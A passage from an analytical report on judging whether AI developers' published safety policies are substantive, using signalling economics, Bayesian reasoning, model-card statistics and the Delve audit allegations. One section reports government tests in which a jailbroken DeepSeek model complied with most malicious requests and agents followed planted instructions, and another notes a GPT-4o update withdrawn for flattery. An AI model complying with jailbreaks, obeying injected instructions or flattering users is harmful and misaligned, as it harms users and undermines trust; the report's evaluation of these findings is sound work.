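| Cards left after removing duplicate risk sections | 322 | 2,672 |
| Unique risk sections as a share of all cards | 1.0% | 0.6% |

In 2024, 52,983 of the 64,116 risk sections contained only the default template text asking the developer to describe the risks. Just 9,668 cards, or 2% of all cards, included substantive information about risk.

Some duplicate warnings are harmless. A developer who uploads ten sizes of one model can reasonably use the same warning for all of them, and someone who adapts a model may rightly repeat the original developer's warnings. These reasons don't justify leaving a template question unanswered. An unanswered question is also easier to spot than the vague entries a company might write in METR's templates, because a sentence about "relevant teams" looks like an answer.

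Newer figures show that more models have cards, but safety information has not increased much. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of roughly two million models had a card by August 2025, with a median length of about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026) covered AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model, for about 98,000 models. A licence was available for 73% of the models and training datasets for 39%, but technical limitations for only 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Several other fields, including intended use, were empty for every model. Many developers do describe what their models are for, so the empty fields probably reflect how the software collected the data.

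The results depend heavily on which models researchers choose. In a manual check, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that 99% of model cards lacked the expected details on unsuitable uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found such uses listed in roughly 60% of the 100 cards it covered. But both papers found technical details more often than most of the information a cautious user would want.

Writing the missing text would not take long. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar ones. But the employee only described existing models and ran no new safety tests on them. A startup could fill in a safety template just as quickly without having done any of the testing.

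### Tests of released models

Outsiders can also test a public model, whether or not its developer has published a policy. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

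Comparing a few companies that differ in many ways cannot isolate the effect of a safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies and DeepSeek has none, so the result is consistent with policies working. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have more money, more safety researchers and more customers who would complain. xAI had a policy too, and its Grok model was still reportedly abused.

The testers also have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI abroad and presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign models. SaferAI, which tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, advises companies on their policies, and the Jais team tested a competitor's model when it evaluated Cohere's Arabic model. These interests are more likely to affect which tests a group chooses and publicises than how it counts refusals. Other researchers can repeat the tests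 on any model whose weights are public.

Most safety policies commit the developer to procedures, such as evaluating a model before release, keeping its weights secure or telling the board about a high score. Even a perfectly neutral test measures only how the finished model answers, not whether the developer followed those procedures. Suppose two startups adapt the same open model for customer service. One runs every test in its policy and finds no problem, while the other ignores its policy. If they trained on similar data, their models may refuse the same requests, because both inherited their refusals from the original model.

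A model can also do badly on a safety test even though its developer followed the policy. Most capability thresholds concern serious help with an attack, and a weak model may answer a malicious question without giving any useful help. Its developer could test it, correctly place it below the threshold and release it with few safeguards. A good result can be equally misleading, since a model may pass a biology test because it knows little biology. A test of downloaded weights can also mislead because it leaves out the filters on the developer's own service.

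A test is much more informative when the policy includes a claim about the model's behaviour. If a startup promises that its model will refuse 95% of requests on a named benchmark, and an independent tester measures 60% on the same version with the same settings, either the startup's claim is wrong or one of them made a testing mistake. Few policies include a figure that outsiders can check in this way.

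## What regulators, customers and researchers can infer from a policy

A reader without test results still knows that the company chose to publish its policy. That choice is informative only if publishing is harder for a company that ignores its policy than for one that follows it.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence worked out the condition for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers cannot see which workers are able. An able worker produces 2 units of output and any other worker produces 1. Schooling adds nothing to output, but *y* units of it take *y*/2 in effort for an able worker and *y* for anyone else, measured in the same units as pay. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to everyone else. If the diploma requires between 1 and 2 units of schooling, the extra pay is worth the effort only for able workers, so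 employers can use the diploma to identify them.

A safety document separates serious developers from the rest under the same condition:

cost to a developer that does the safety work < benefit of publishing < cost to a developer that does not

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing brings a company $200,000 in goodwill and easier sales. A full set of dated test results costs $50,000 to publish for a company that has already run the tests, and $500,000 for one that would first have to build a testing programme, so only the first company will publish them. Filling in a template costs either company about $5,000, so both will do it. Because the template makes a policy cheaper for both, readers can no longer use the policy to tell the two companies apart.

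Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows that cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that anyone can make freely and nobody can verify, can still inform when the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing. In a standard version of their model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, while the speaker wants a guess that is slightly too high.

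Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards is a number from 0 to 1, and the developer wants readers to guess 0.1 too high. Readers cannot believe an exact figure, because every developer would inflate it. They can believe a developer that says only "ours are weak" for anything below 0.3 or "ours are adequate" for anything above. Readers would then guess 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers below 0.3 prefer the first statement, and those above it prefer the second. If developers want readers to guess 0.25 or more too high, readers cannot believe any statement.

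A company seeking customers or hoping to avoid regulation usually wants readers to think as highly of its safeguards as possible. If so, readers can infer nothing from its bare assurance that it takes safety seriously. They can infer somewhat more from a written policy, because employees and journalists can quote it later, and in some places a false statement in it is illegal.

### How far publication should change a reader's mind

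Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gave, before seeing the evidence, that a developer's commitment is substantive rather than ceremonial. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the commitment is substantive than if it is ceremonial.

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks 30% of developers would carry out a safety policy and the other 70% would treat one as a ceremony. In the first group 90% publish a policy, and in the second 60% do. The likelihood ratio of publication is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43, so the posterior odds are 0.64, which means a developer that publishes a policy has about a 39% chance of being one that would carry it out. Counting companies gives the same answer. Out of 100 developers,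 27 from the first group and 42 from the second publish, and 27 is 39% of 69.

As copying gets cheaper, more ceremonial developers publish. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Ceremonial developers that publish | Likelihood ratio of publishing | Belief if the developer publishes | Belief if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 33% | 18% |
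| 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, copying is free and both kinds of developer publish equally often, so readers learn nothing from a policy or its absence. The absence of a policy can still be informative if nearly every substantive developer publishes one. If 99% of substantive and 90% of ceremonial developers publish, a policy raises the reader's belief that a developer is substantive only from 30% to 32%, but the absence of one lowers it to 4%. Free templates make this situation more likely because they leave substantive developers little excuse for having no policy.

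That inference holds only among companies that face similar expectations. The best-known Chinese developers have published no frontier safety policy. If 95% of substantive and 98% of ceremonial Chinese developers stay silent (invented figures again), silence lowers the probability that a developer is substantive only from 30% to 29%. A reader who applied the American rates to DeepSeek would become far too confident that it does no serious safety work.

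Readers whose initial estimates differ widely will still be far from agreement after reading a policy. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a sceptic's estimate from 10% to 14% and an optimist's from 60% to 69%.

### What a regulator can do with a policy

A policy is most useful to a regulator as a list of records that should exist. Magic's policy, for example, implies a LiveCodeBench score for every training run and a quarterly report to the board. A company that follows its policy can produce such records quickly. Otherwise it would have to forge them, which is riskier than publishing a vague promise.

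The wording of the policy limits how much a regulator can do with the records. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that outsiders cannot verify these policies. One complaint concerns OpenAI's original threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", wording that reasonable people could read differently. The paper cites British government guidance that sets a better standard, under which observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached the threshold. G42's reference to "introductory biology experience" does not meet that standard, while Magic's 50% threshold meets it fairly well.

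Pistillo also wants standards bodies to define common early-warning abilities that every policy could adopt by reference, since policies that measure different things are hard to compare. Shared definitions would make a breach easier to recognise, but they would also make the text even easier to copy. A regulator would then learn less from the policy and more from the results a company reports against it.

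California's SB 53 makes some false statements about a company's safety framework illegal, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. They give three reasons why current policies are weak tools for accountability. First, discretionary phrases leave a regulator little to verify. Second, companies postpone the details of their safeguards, so nobody can judge them in advance. Third, thin descriptions of governance give little confidence that anyone will carry out the commitments consistently. A company that says it "may consider" a pause cannot break that commitment, so a regulator who acts only on broken commitments gives companies a reason to promise less.

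### Complaints about misleading AI claims

The closest legal actions so far concern claims about what AI products can do, not how safe they are. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment of the founder of Nate, an e-commerce startup, and the Securities and Exchange Commission filed a civil complaint. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), the authorities alleged that Nate had raised about $42 million through false statements about its AI.

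Private plaintiffs have brought similar claims. Law360 (2024) describes a proposed class action against Innodata, a software and data engineering company. Its investors said the share price fell more than 30% after a research firm called its AI "smoke and mirrors". The *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024) against accessiBe concerns a product closer to a safety template. The company sold a website add-on that was supposed to replace the manual work of making a site usable for people with disabilities, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars. By the company's account, the add-on took minutes to install and used AI to repair the site's code.

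These accusations are unproven, but they show what such a case requires. Each involves a claim about a product that existed at the time, and money that somebody paid because of that claim. A developer that skips a test for biological risks causes no comparable loss unless something goes badly wrong. Investors and customers therefore have less reason to sue over a safety policy than over an exaggerated demonstration, so enforcement falls mainly to public authorities.

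A company's statements about what it has done are more useful to a regulator than its promises. If a company says "We evaluated every model we released this year" but skipped one, a regulator can prove the statement false with a release list and a test log. A startup that wrote "We will evaluate every model" may have been sincere even if it later ran out of money and stopped.

A regulator cannot learn from either kind of statement how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, whether they tested the versions that staff use internally, or how leadership responded to high scores. SB 53 gives the state some of this information. According to *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large frontier developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must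 also give the staff responsible for such risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against those employees if they go to the authorities.

California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law, so the state may know of a failure that customers and researchers cannot see. A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to give the state internal-use assessments, so a regulator may have little besides the company's published policy and whatever employees choose to disclose.

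### What a policy adds for a customer

Business customers usually have other documents from an AI supplier. One of the most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, such as limits on who can access customer data. A "Type II" report covers whether those controls worked over a set period.

| Document | Who vouches for it | What it covers | Where it falls short |
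|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The supplier, with legal remedies | Price, service, data and liability | Rarely mentions severe risks |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | Listed security controls over a set period | Does not cover dangerous capabilities |
| Safety policy | The supplier alone | Severe risks, thresholds and halting conditions | The supplier can rewrite it |

The policy is the only one of the three that deals with severe risks. A customer can learn from its halting conditions when the supplier might delay or withhold a model that the customer's product needs. Stelling and colleagues add that companies building on frontier models can use assessments of these policies to see which operational and liability risks they might inherit. But a customer has no claim against a supplier that quietly drops a clause unless the contract refers to the policy or requires notice of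 changes.

A SOC 2 report can support the part of a safety policy that covers protecting model weights. The accountants' opinion is evidence of that protection if the listed controls cover the systems that store the weights. It is not evidence that anyone tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, so a customer would be wrong to treat the report as general proof of safety.

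### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is worth more than a policy because an outsider has checked the company. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that helps other companies obtain such certificates, of faking the check. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, in the business magazine Inc., described the allegations and how customers, several of them AI startups, reacted. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Both outlets attribute the accusation to the anonymous author and report that Delve disputes it.

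*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an analysis of leaked audit documents by an author who writes as a former client, found the same phrase about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes the 493 reports as "nearly identical". The count doesn't support that stronger claim, since two long reports can share a phrase and differ in much else.

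Delve's defence explains shared phrases well. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, so overlap between reports is expected. It calls its templates "starting points only" and says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Developers with similar safety policies could truthfully give much the same explanation.

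The reports' shared findings are harder to explain. DeepDelver examined 259 Type II reports, and in every one the auditor concluded that one control could not be tested because the client had made no significant changes to key people, roles or responsibilities. If each company had a 95% chance of getting through the three-month period without such a change, an invented and generous figure, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million. Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%. Another conclusion was missing the same word in all 259 reports.

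Delve's chief executive told clients that the leaked spreadsheet linked to draft reports, so auditors might have replaced the standard text before signing. DeepDelver argues that a draft should not contain conclusions before an auditor has seen the evidence. DeepDelver is anonymous, and Sherry mentions speculation about a link to one of Delve's competitors.

Later statements partly support the accusation but don't prove fraud. Sherry reports that one customer, Wispr Flow, ran an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Kaushik, writing as Delve's chief executive, conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He also called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data. Delve dropped some audit firms, offered free re-audits and stopped all automation that touched the auditors'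 work. In May 2026 Chio, whose own company sells tools for checking suppliers, wrote that the allegations remained unproven.

The accounting profession treats this pattern as a warning sign in any firm. In May 2026 the AICPA, the profession's American body, issued guidance for the reviewers who check accountants' work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The article does not name Delve. When reviewers see signs such as unreasonably fast audits, they may select several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. The AICPA warns that reading a single file is often not enough. A customer normally receives only one report from each supplier, and a copied report can look convincing on its own.

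DeepDelver also describes how a template became a false statement at the author's own company. Staff had no time to rewrite the template policies, so they adopted them knowing they were inaccurate. Some large customers never read the resulting report. Others asked for the documents behind it, such as the results of a penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) that had never taken place, and the company lost several deals. The account is anonymous and one-sided, but what it describes could happen without malice at a startup where a small team has a deadline and a form that is already filled in.

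DeepDelver says the sales pitch promised certification for ten hours of work instead of hundreds, and that the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations. Quick certification doesn't prove fraud, but if careful and careless companies can both get the certificate for the same small amount of time and money, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with a free template.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a bad certificate may themselves be liable. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to interpret SOC 2 reports and not just collect them. Frontier safety policies offer less assurance than these certificates, since most have no outside auditor whose work anyone could review.

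### What researchers measure when they count policies

The number of published policies measures how far the practice has spread, but it can rise quickly without any increase in safety work. In the invented example with 100 developers, suppose templates raise the share of ceremonial developers that publish from 10% to 60%. The number of policies rises from 34 to 69, while the number of developers that do the safety work stays at 30. The share of publishers that mean what they wrote falls from 79% to 39%.

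Studying only the companies that published a policy creates a subtler error. Suppose half of all developers are serious about safety, half are under outside pressure, the two traits are independent, and a company publishes a policy if it has at least one of them.

| Out of 100 developers | Serious | Not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 25 publish | 25 publish |
| Not under pressure | 25 publish | 25 stay silent |

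Among the companies that published a policy, half of those under pressure are serious, compared with all of those not under pressure. A researcher who looked only at published policies would conclude that pressure makes companies insincere, although across the whole group pressure makes no difference to how many are serious. Comparisons of early and late signatories can go wrong in the same way if they leave out companies that never signed. Delmas and Montes-Sancho avoided this problem in their study of electric utilities by including 49 that never joined the programme.

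Scores have a similar weakness when readers treat them as measures of conduct. The White House study and the ratings by Stelling and colleagues both rest on published documents, so they support conclusions only about those documents. A reader can conclude that eleven companies published nothing about securing model weights, but would be guessing to say that those companies left their weights unprotected.

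Changes between versions are also easy to misread. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat unless a company publishes a log of changes with reasons. Naver's deleted evaluation rule could be either. A researcher who counts every deletion as backsliding would penalise a company for removing a promise that never suited its business, but not a competitor that keeps the same promise and ignores it.

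### Policies in other languages and unfamiliar forms

Failing to find a policy from a Chinese or Korean company is strong evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has published a policy in its own language. If an English-only search would find such a policy 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 44%. If a researcher who reads the language and knows where local companies publish would find it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 5%. Researchers should therefore report how they searched along with what they found.

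Zhang and colleagues studied Chinese companies and regulation directly, so the conclusion about the three Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments does not rest on English searches alone. Nobody has reported a comparable search for less prominent developers.

Publishing only in Chinese or Korean is very weak evidence of whether a company means its commitments. The regulator, the employees and most of the customers who might hold Naver to a promise read Korean. A company may publish an English version because it wants foreign partners to understand its policy, or only because it wants to impress them. Readers should give the choice of language a likelihood ratio of about 1 until there is evidence that serious companies choose differently from the rest.

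Translation can also distort scores. Chinese national standards use the character 应 (*yīng*) for a requirement and 宜 (*yí*) for a recommendation, but an English translation can turn both into "should". A researcher who grades a policy on how firm its wording is would then mark a requirement as optional. Companies may use these words more loosely than standards bodies do, so it is safest for someone who reads the language to grade the original.

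Readers can misjudge a policy by its form, as they can by its language. METR's nine elements describe what American laboratories put in their policies. A developer in China may cover some of the same ground through an industry pledge, a filing with the authorities and an internal procedure, none of which looks like a frontier safety framework. Pistillo, for example, treats the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 as similar to the Seoul commitments.

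Researchers can compare such documents by what they require. A useful rule, in any form, identifies a danger, specifies what evidence will trigger action, and makes someone responsible for acting. The Chinese pledge is weak by this standard because it calls for companies to define baselines but sets none. A security filing may have strict rules on illegal content but none on biological weapons. Researchers can report these gaps without assuming that a company is careless because its documents look different from Anthropic's.

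## Cheap signals that separate substantive from ceremonial commitments

Grading a safety policy thoroughly takes a lot of expert time. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, and suggests surveying more than 20 experts or hiring auditors who can see confidential documents. A customer choosing between two startups may have an hour. In that time they can look for cheap signals, meaning evidence that is easy for a reader to check but hard for a developer without real safety practices to produce.

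A good signal takes only minutes to check and is usually present only when the developer does the work. It also has to stay hard to imitate once developers know that people look for it, and many otherwise good signals become easy to imitate. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened when the job site Freelancer.com gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers then gave more weight to applicants' work histories.

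No known study has tested any of the following nine signals against what AI developers actually do. The available data come from factories, company hotlines, annual reports and the wording of safety policies.

### Signals in the policy text

The easiest check is whether a company has filled in a template's blanks with numbers, names and dates. The best evidence for this signal, a link between vague climate promises and faster emissions growth, is mixed. Slides by Bingler and colleagues show the link for 2017 to 2020 but not for 2010 to 2020 as a whole. Even for the later years, their model explains only about 7% of the variation in total emissions growth.

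A developer can fake this signal by adding an arbitrary number, or by choosing a threshold so high that its models will not reach it for years. Comparing the threshold with the company's latest published score can reveal the second problem. A number that has survived a revision also deserves more trust than a new one, because Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that developers often remove numbers from their thresholds when they revise their policies. Google DeepMind, for example, removed "(e.g. 2x)" from its threshold for accelerating AI research, and xAI replaced a numerical limit on its model's dishonesty rate with a general statement about acceptable risk.

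Promises should also fit the product. A company that lets anyone download its models cannot protect their weights afterwards, so a copied promise to guard them suggests that nobody compared the template with the business. The promise still makes sense for models the company has not yet released, and a careful company would say so. This signal rests mostly on reasoning, with some support from the study of hospitals that adapted a quality programme to their own needs. A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a language model can now easily tailor a policy to a company.

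A change log takes longer to check, because the reader has to compare two versions of the policy to see whether the company disclosed what it weakened. Zhu did this for twelve revisions by the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes, such as a different threshold or a weaker obligation. They clearly identified 36% of these changes, partly identified 34% and left out 30%.

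About three-quarters of the changes to existing promises weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a promise. If a partial mention counts as disclosure, the figures fall to 33% and 30%. Meta, for instance, plainly recorded that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence" when it went from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least once a year.

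Naver is the only small or non-Western developer whose revisions Zhu could trace. It clearly identified seven of its 24 material changes. One of the seven was the removal of its quarterly evaluation rule, which counts as identified because Naver's press release explained that it was replacing a single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. The deletion therefore looks less like a quiet retreat than it would from the two policy texts alone.

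These figures describe how fully companies explain their revisions, and a company with a better log does not necessarily run more tests. The coding is also uncertain, because only language models checked Zhu's judgments independently, and they often disagreed about whether a change was clearly or only partly announced. A log that lists only improvements is easy to write, so the useful sign is that a company openly lists the promises it has weakened and gives its reasons. Some developers have no revisions to explain. Magic has published one labelled version, although in July 2024 it replaced the comparison scores behind its 50% trigger without changing the version number.

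### Signals in the company's record

To check whether promised reports arrive on time, a reader can list the dates in the policy and search for each document. G42's first transparency report appeared early, but there is no sign of the second. In a clearer example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. Such cases are the only evidence for this signal. A company can fake it by publishing a report on time with no test results, so a missing report is more informative than a punctual one.

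A company gives stronger evidence of a substantive commitment when it cites its policy in a model release and reports results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic stated in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones and so did not need a full assessment. The officer responsible for the policy oversaw that decision. A small developer could write a similar note, but G42's release of Jais 2 did not include one.

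The note should specify which version of the model the company tested, because further training can change the results. When the Future of Life Institute asked three companies about this, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and xAI replied that they had released the same version they tested. OpenAI had tested an earlier version and then confirmed its automated results on the final one.

There is no data on how well published results predict a company's conduct. But inventing results is risky, because anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark. A company that wants to cheat is therefore more likely to choose easy tests than to invent results.

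Admitting a failure or delay is a better-supported signal of a substantive commitment. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied American facilities that reported their own legal violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and agreed to monitor themselves. They matched 688 of these facilities with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. Among facilities that had to report toxic releases, those that had disclosed violations went on to have 20% fewer abnormal releases, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, relative to the matched group.

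That improvement was clear only at facilities with clean records, where abnormal releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily be chance. Toffel and Short's 2011 journal version also found that self-reporting facilities complied better with the law afterwards. It is unclear whether a young AI startup is more like the facilities with clean records or those with recent violations.

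The facilities also benefited from coming forward, because the agency reduced their penalties. An AI startup usually gets no such reward, which should make its admissions rarer but more credible. A company can still confess to something trivial, or present a commercial delay as caution. In a credible admission, the company names the fault and accepts some loss, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it too flattering.

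### Signals from other people

If a policy names an outside tester, a reader can check the claim on the tester's website or by emailing the tester. Toffel and Short cite several studies in which independently monitored or certified programmes improved companies' compliance, although most research on self-regulation found little effect. Bingler and colleagues found, however, that companies that had announced independently verified emissions targets made about as many vague promises as other companies.

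A tester's confirmation is also hard to interpret without details, because there are no standardised external audits of safety policies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The useful details are which model the tester examined, what tests it ran, who paid, and whether it could have published a bad result. A developer can fake this signal by hiring a lenient firm, and the allegations against Delve suggest that such firms may not be hard to find.

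Many policies give an address for reporting concerns, and a reader can check whether anyone answers. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 firms through their hotlines. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. But over 90% replied promptly, and the firms' characteristics explained little about how they responded.

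A reply is weak evidence because nearly every firm sends one. How a firm invites reports is a more useful clue. Soltes found that the 13% of firms that discouraged anonymity were more likely to have signs of weak internal controls and more recent regulatory violations. American law effectively requires listed companies to have such hotlines, and most firms in the study paid a third party to run them, so the results may not apply to a startup with one shared inbox. A reader should ask a genuine question, such as which version of the policy applied to the latest model, rather than invent an allegation.

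The last signal is dedicated safety staff. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for their numbers, xAI listed four full-time technical safety staff, while Zhipu treated its number as confidential. The institute later reported 20 to 30 for Zhipu. Headcounts do not show whether these people can delay a release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. Inflection scored poorly overall and has no safety policy on record, so even this stricter measure is a poor way to tell companies apart. A startup can also give an engineer a new title without changing the engineer's work, so published test reports under that person's name are better evidence.

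### The signals ranked

The ranking is based on both how well each signal should separate serious developers from others and how hard it is to fake. The times are rough estimates for a small developer with short documents.

| Rank | Signal | Minutes | Evidence | Easiest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model release cites the policy and gives results | 10 | Reasoning only | Choose easy tests |
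| 2 | Outside tester confirms its work | 5 | Mixed data from other industries | Hire an undemanding tester |
| 3 | Admitted failure or delay | 5 | Data from factories | Confess to something trivial |
| 4 | Promised reports arrive on time | 5 | Reasoning and single cases | Publish a report without results |
| 5 | Change log lists weakened promises, with reasons | 10 | Data on policy wording, none on conduct | List only improvements |
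| 6 | Numbers, names and dates in the blanks | 10 | Mixed data from climate promises | Type in a safe number |
| 7 | Staff whose job is the work | 5 | Reasoning and a few company answers | Change a job title |
| 8 | Promises fit the product | 5 | Mostly reasoning | Have a language model adapt the text |
| 9 | Reporting address answers | 5 | Data suggesting it separates firms poorly | Answer the email |

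Published results rank first because they are the most direct evidence that somebody ran the tests, although no data backs them as a signal. A reader who trusts only measured effects would rank admitted failures first.

Several other features of a policy, including its length and the standards it cites, are easy to notice but should barely affect a reader's judgment. Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words but did not clearly mention 67% of the material changes. Google DeepMind's explanation of its version 3.1 ran to 358 words and did not clearly mention 48%. A developer can cite another technical standard in one line without changing any test.

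Signatures are weak evidence too. Many Seoul signatories published no policy. In the climate study, companies that supported a voluntary disclosure standard made vaguer commitments than other companies, with a share of vague commitments three to four percentage points higher. Similarity to another company's text is also weak evidence on its own, because it has many innocent explanations.

Companies' descriptions of their own progress are also a poor signal. Zhipu, xAI and OpenAI all told the Future of Life Institute that they had published a safety framework and were still implementing it, although Zhipu had published none.

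### One hour with a small developer

Tarnfield is a hypothetical startup with 30 employees that trains coding models and lets anyone download them. It published a policy based on METR's pre-frontier template in March 2025 and revised it in June 2026. A reader who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Tarnfield's commitments are substantive spends an hour on the nine checks.

All the likelihood ratios in the table are invented, and the reader multiplies the odds by each one in turn. The first pair of number columns treats every finding as independent, and the second pair adjusts for the findings in the rows above.

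| Check | What the reader finds | Ratio alone | Belief | Ratio given earlier findings | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks (10 min) | Scores on named benchmarks, a job title, an auditor's name | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Fit (5 min) | Promise to guard weights covers only unreleased models | 1.2 | 44% | 1.1 | 41% |
| Change log (10 min) | Explains a higher coding threshold, but omits a move from quarterly to half-yearly talks with the auditor | 0.8 | 38% | 0.8 | 36% |
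| Reports (5 min) | Yearly report came out two months late, with results | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 | 40% |
| Latest release (10 min) | Cites the policy and gives scores for the released version | 3 | 71% | 2 | 58% |
| Failure or delay (5 min) | Nothing found | 0.9 | 68% | 0.9 | 55% |
| Outside tester (5 min) | Auditor confirms that it reran the benchmarks | 2.5 | 84% | 1.5 | 65% |
| Reporting address (5 min) | Head of evaluations replies the next day | 1.1 | 86% | 1 | 65% |
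| Staff (5 min) | Head of evaluations signs the test reports | 1.3 | 89% | 1 | 65% |

The 89% is too high because it counts some of the evidence twice. Suppose 60% of substantive developers and 40% of ceremonial ones set benchmark thresholds in their policies, a ratio of 1.5, and 45% and 15% publish results against those thresholds, a ratio of 3. A company can only publish results against thresholds it has set, so the same 45% and 15% do both, and the combined ratio is 3. Multiplying the two ratios would give 4.5. Publishing results adds only a factor of 2 to the 1.5 from setting thresholds.

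The auditor's confirmation similarly overlaps with the published results. It makes invented scores unlikely, but it concerns the same tests. The reply and the signed reports come from the person who ran those tests, so they add almost no further evidence. One conscientious employee could account for most of the good findings, but the naive calculation counts them as independent evidence.

With the same adjusted ratios, a sceptic who started at 10% would end at 32%, and an optimist who started at 60% would end at 87%.

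Nearly all the evidence also concerns testing. None of it shows that Tarnfield would stop a profitable release, so the 65% applies to the testing promises, and the estimate for the halting promises should stay closer to 30%. The most useful next step would be to ask why the company now talks to its auditor half as often and why it did not mention the change.

### Adjusting for small developers

A ten-person startup may reasonably have no safety team, as long as someone is responsible for safety, has time for it and can get a release delayed. One engineer who spends two days a week on evaluations, with help from a contractor, could be enough for a company that adapts existing models. Having only four safety staff is more of a concern at a much larger company that trains frontier models, such as xAI.

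Small companies also have fewer chances to produce some signals. Suppose a serious developer publicly delays 10% of its releases for safety reasons, and a careless one delays 2%. After two releases, 81% of serious developers and 96% of careless ones would have had no delays, so the absence of a delay has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 and barely counts against the company. After twenty releases, the figures would be 12% and 67%, and the ratio would fall to 0.18, making the absence of a delay a real warning sign.

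The same reasoning applies to change logs and yearly reports. If a policy is six months old, a reader should skip these checks rather than score them as failures. A small developer can still publish benchmark results with its first model, because its engineers probably ran several of the tests during development.

### Adjusting for non-Western developers

For a company in China or South Korea, the evidence may be in a regulatory filing, a local-language press release or a survey answer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai reported having a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold, while OpenAI and xAI reported no such requirement.

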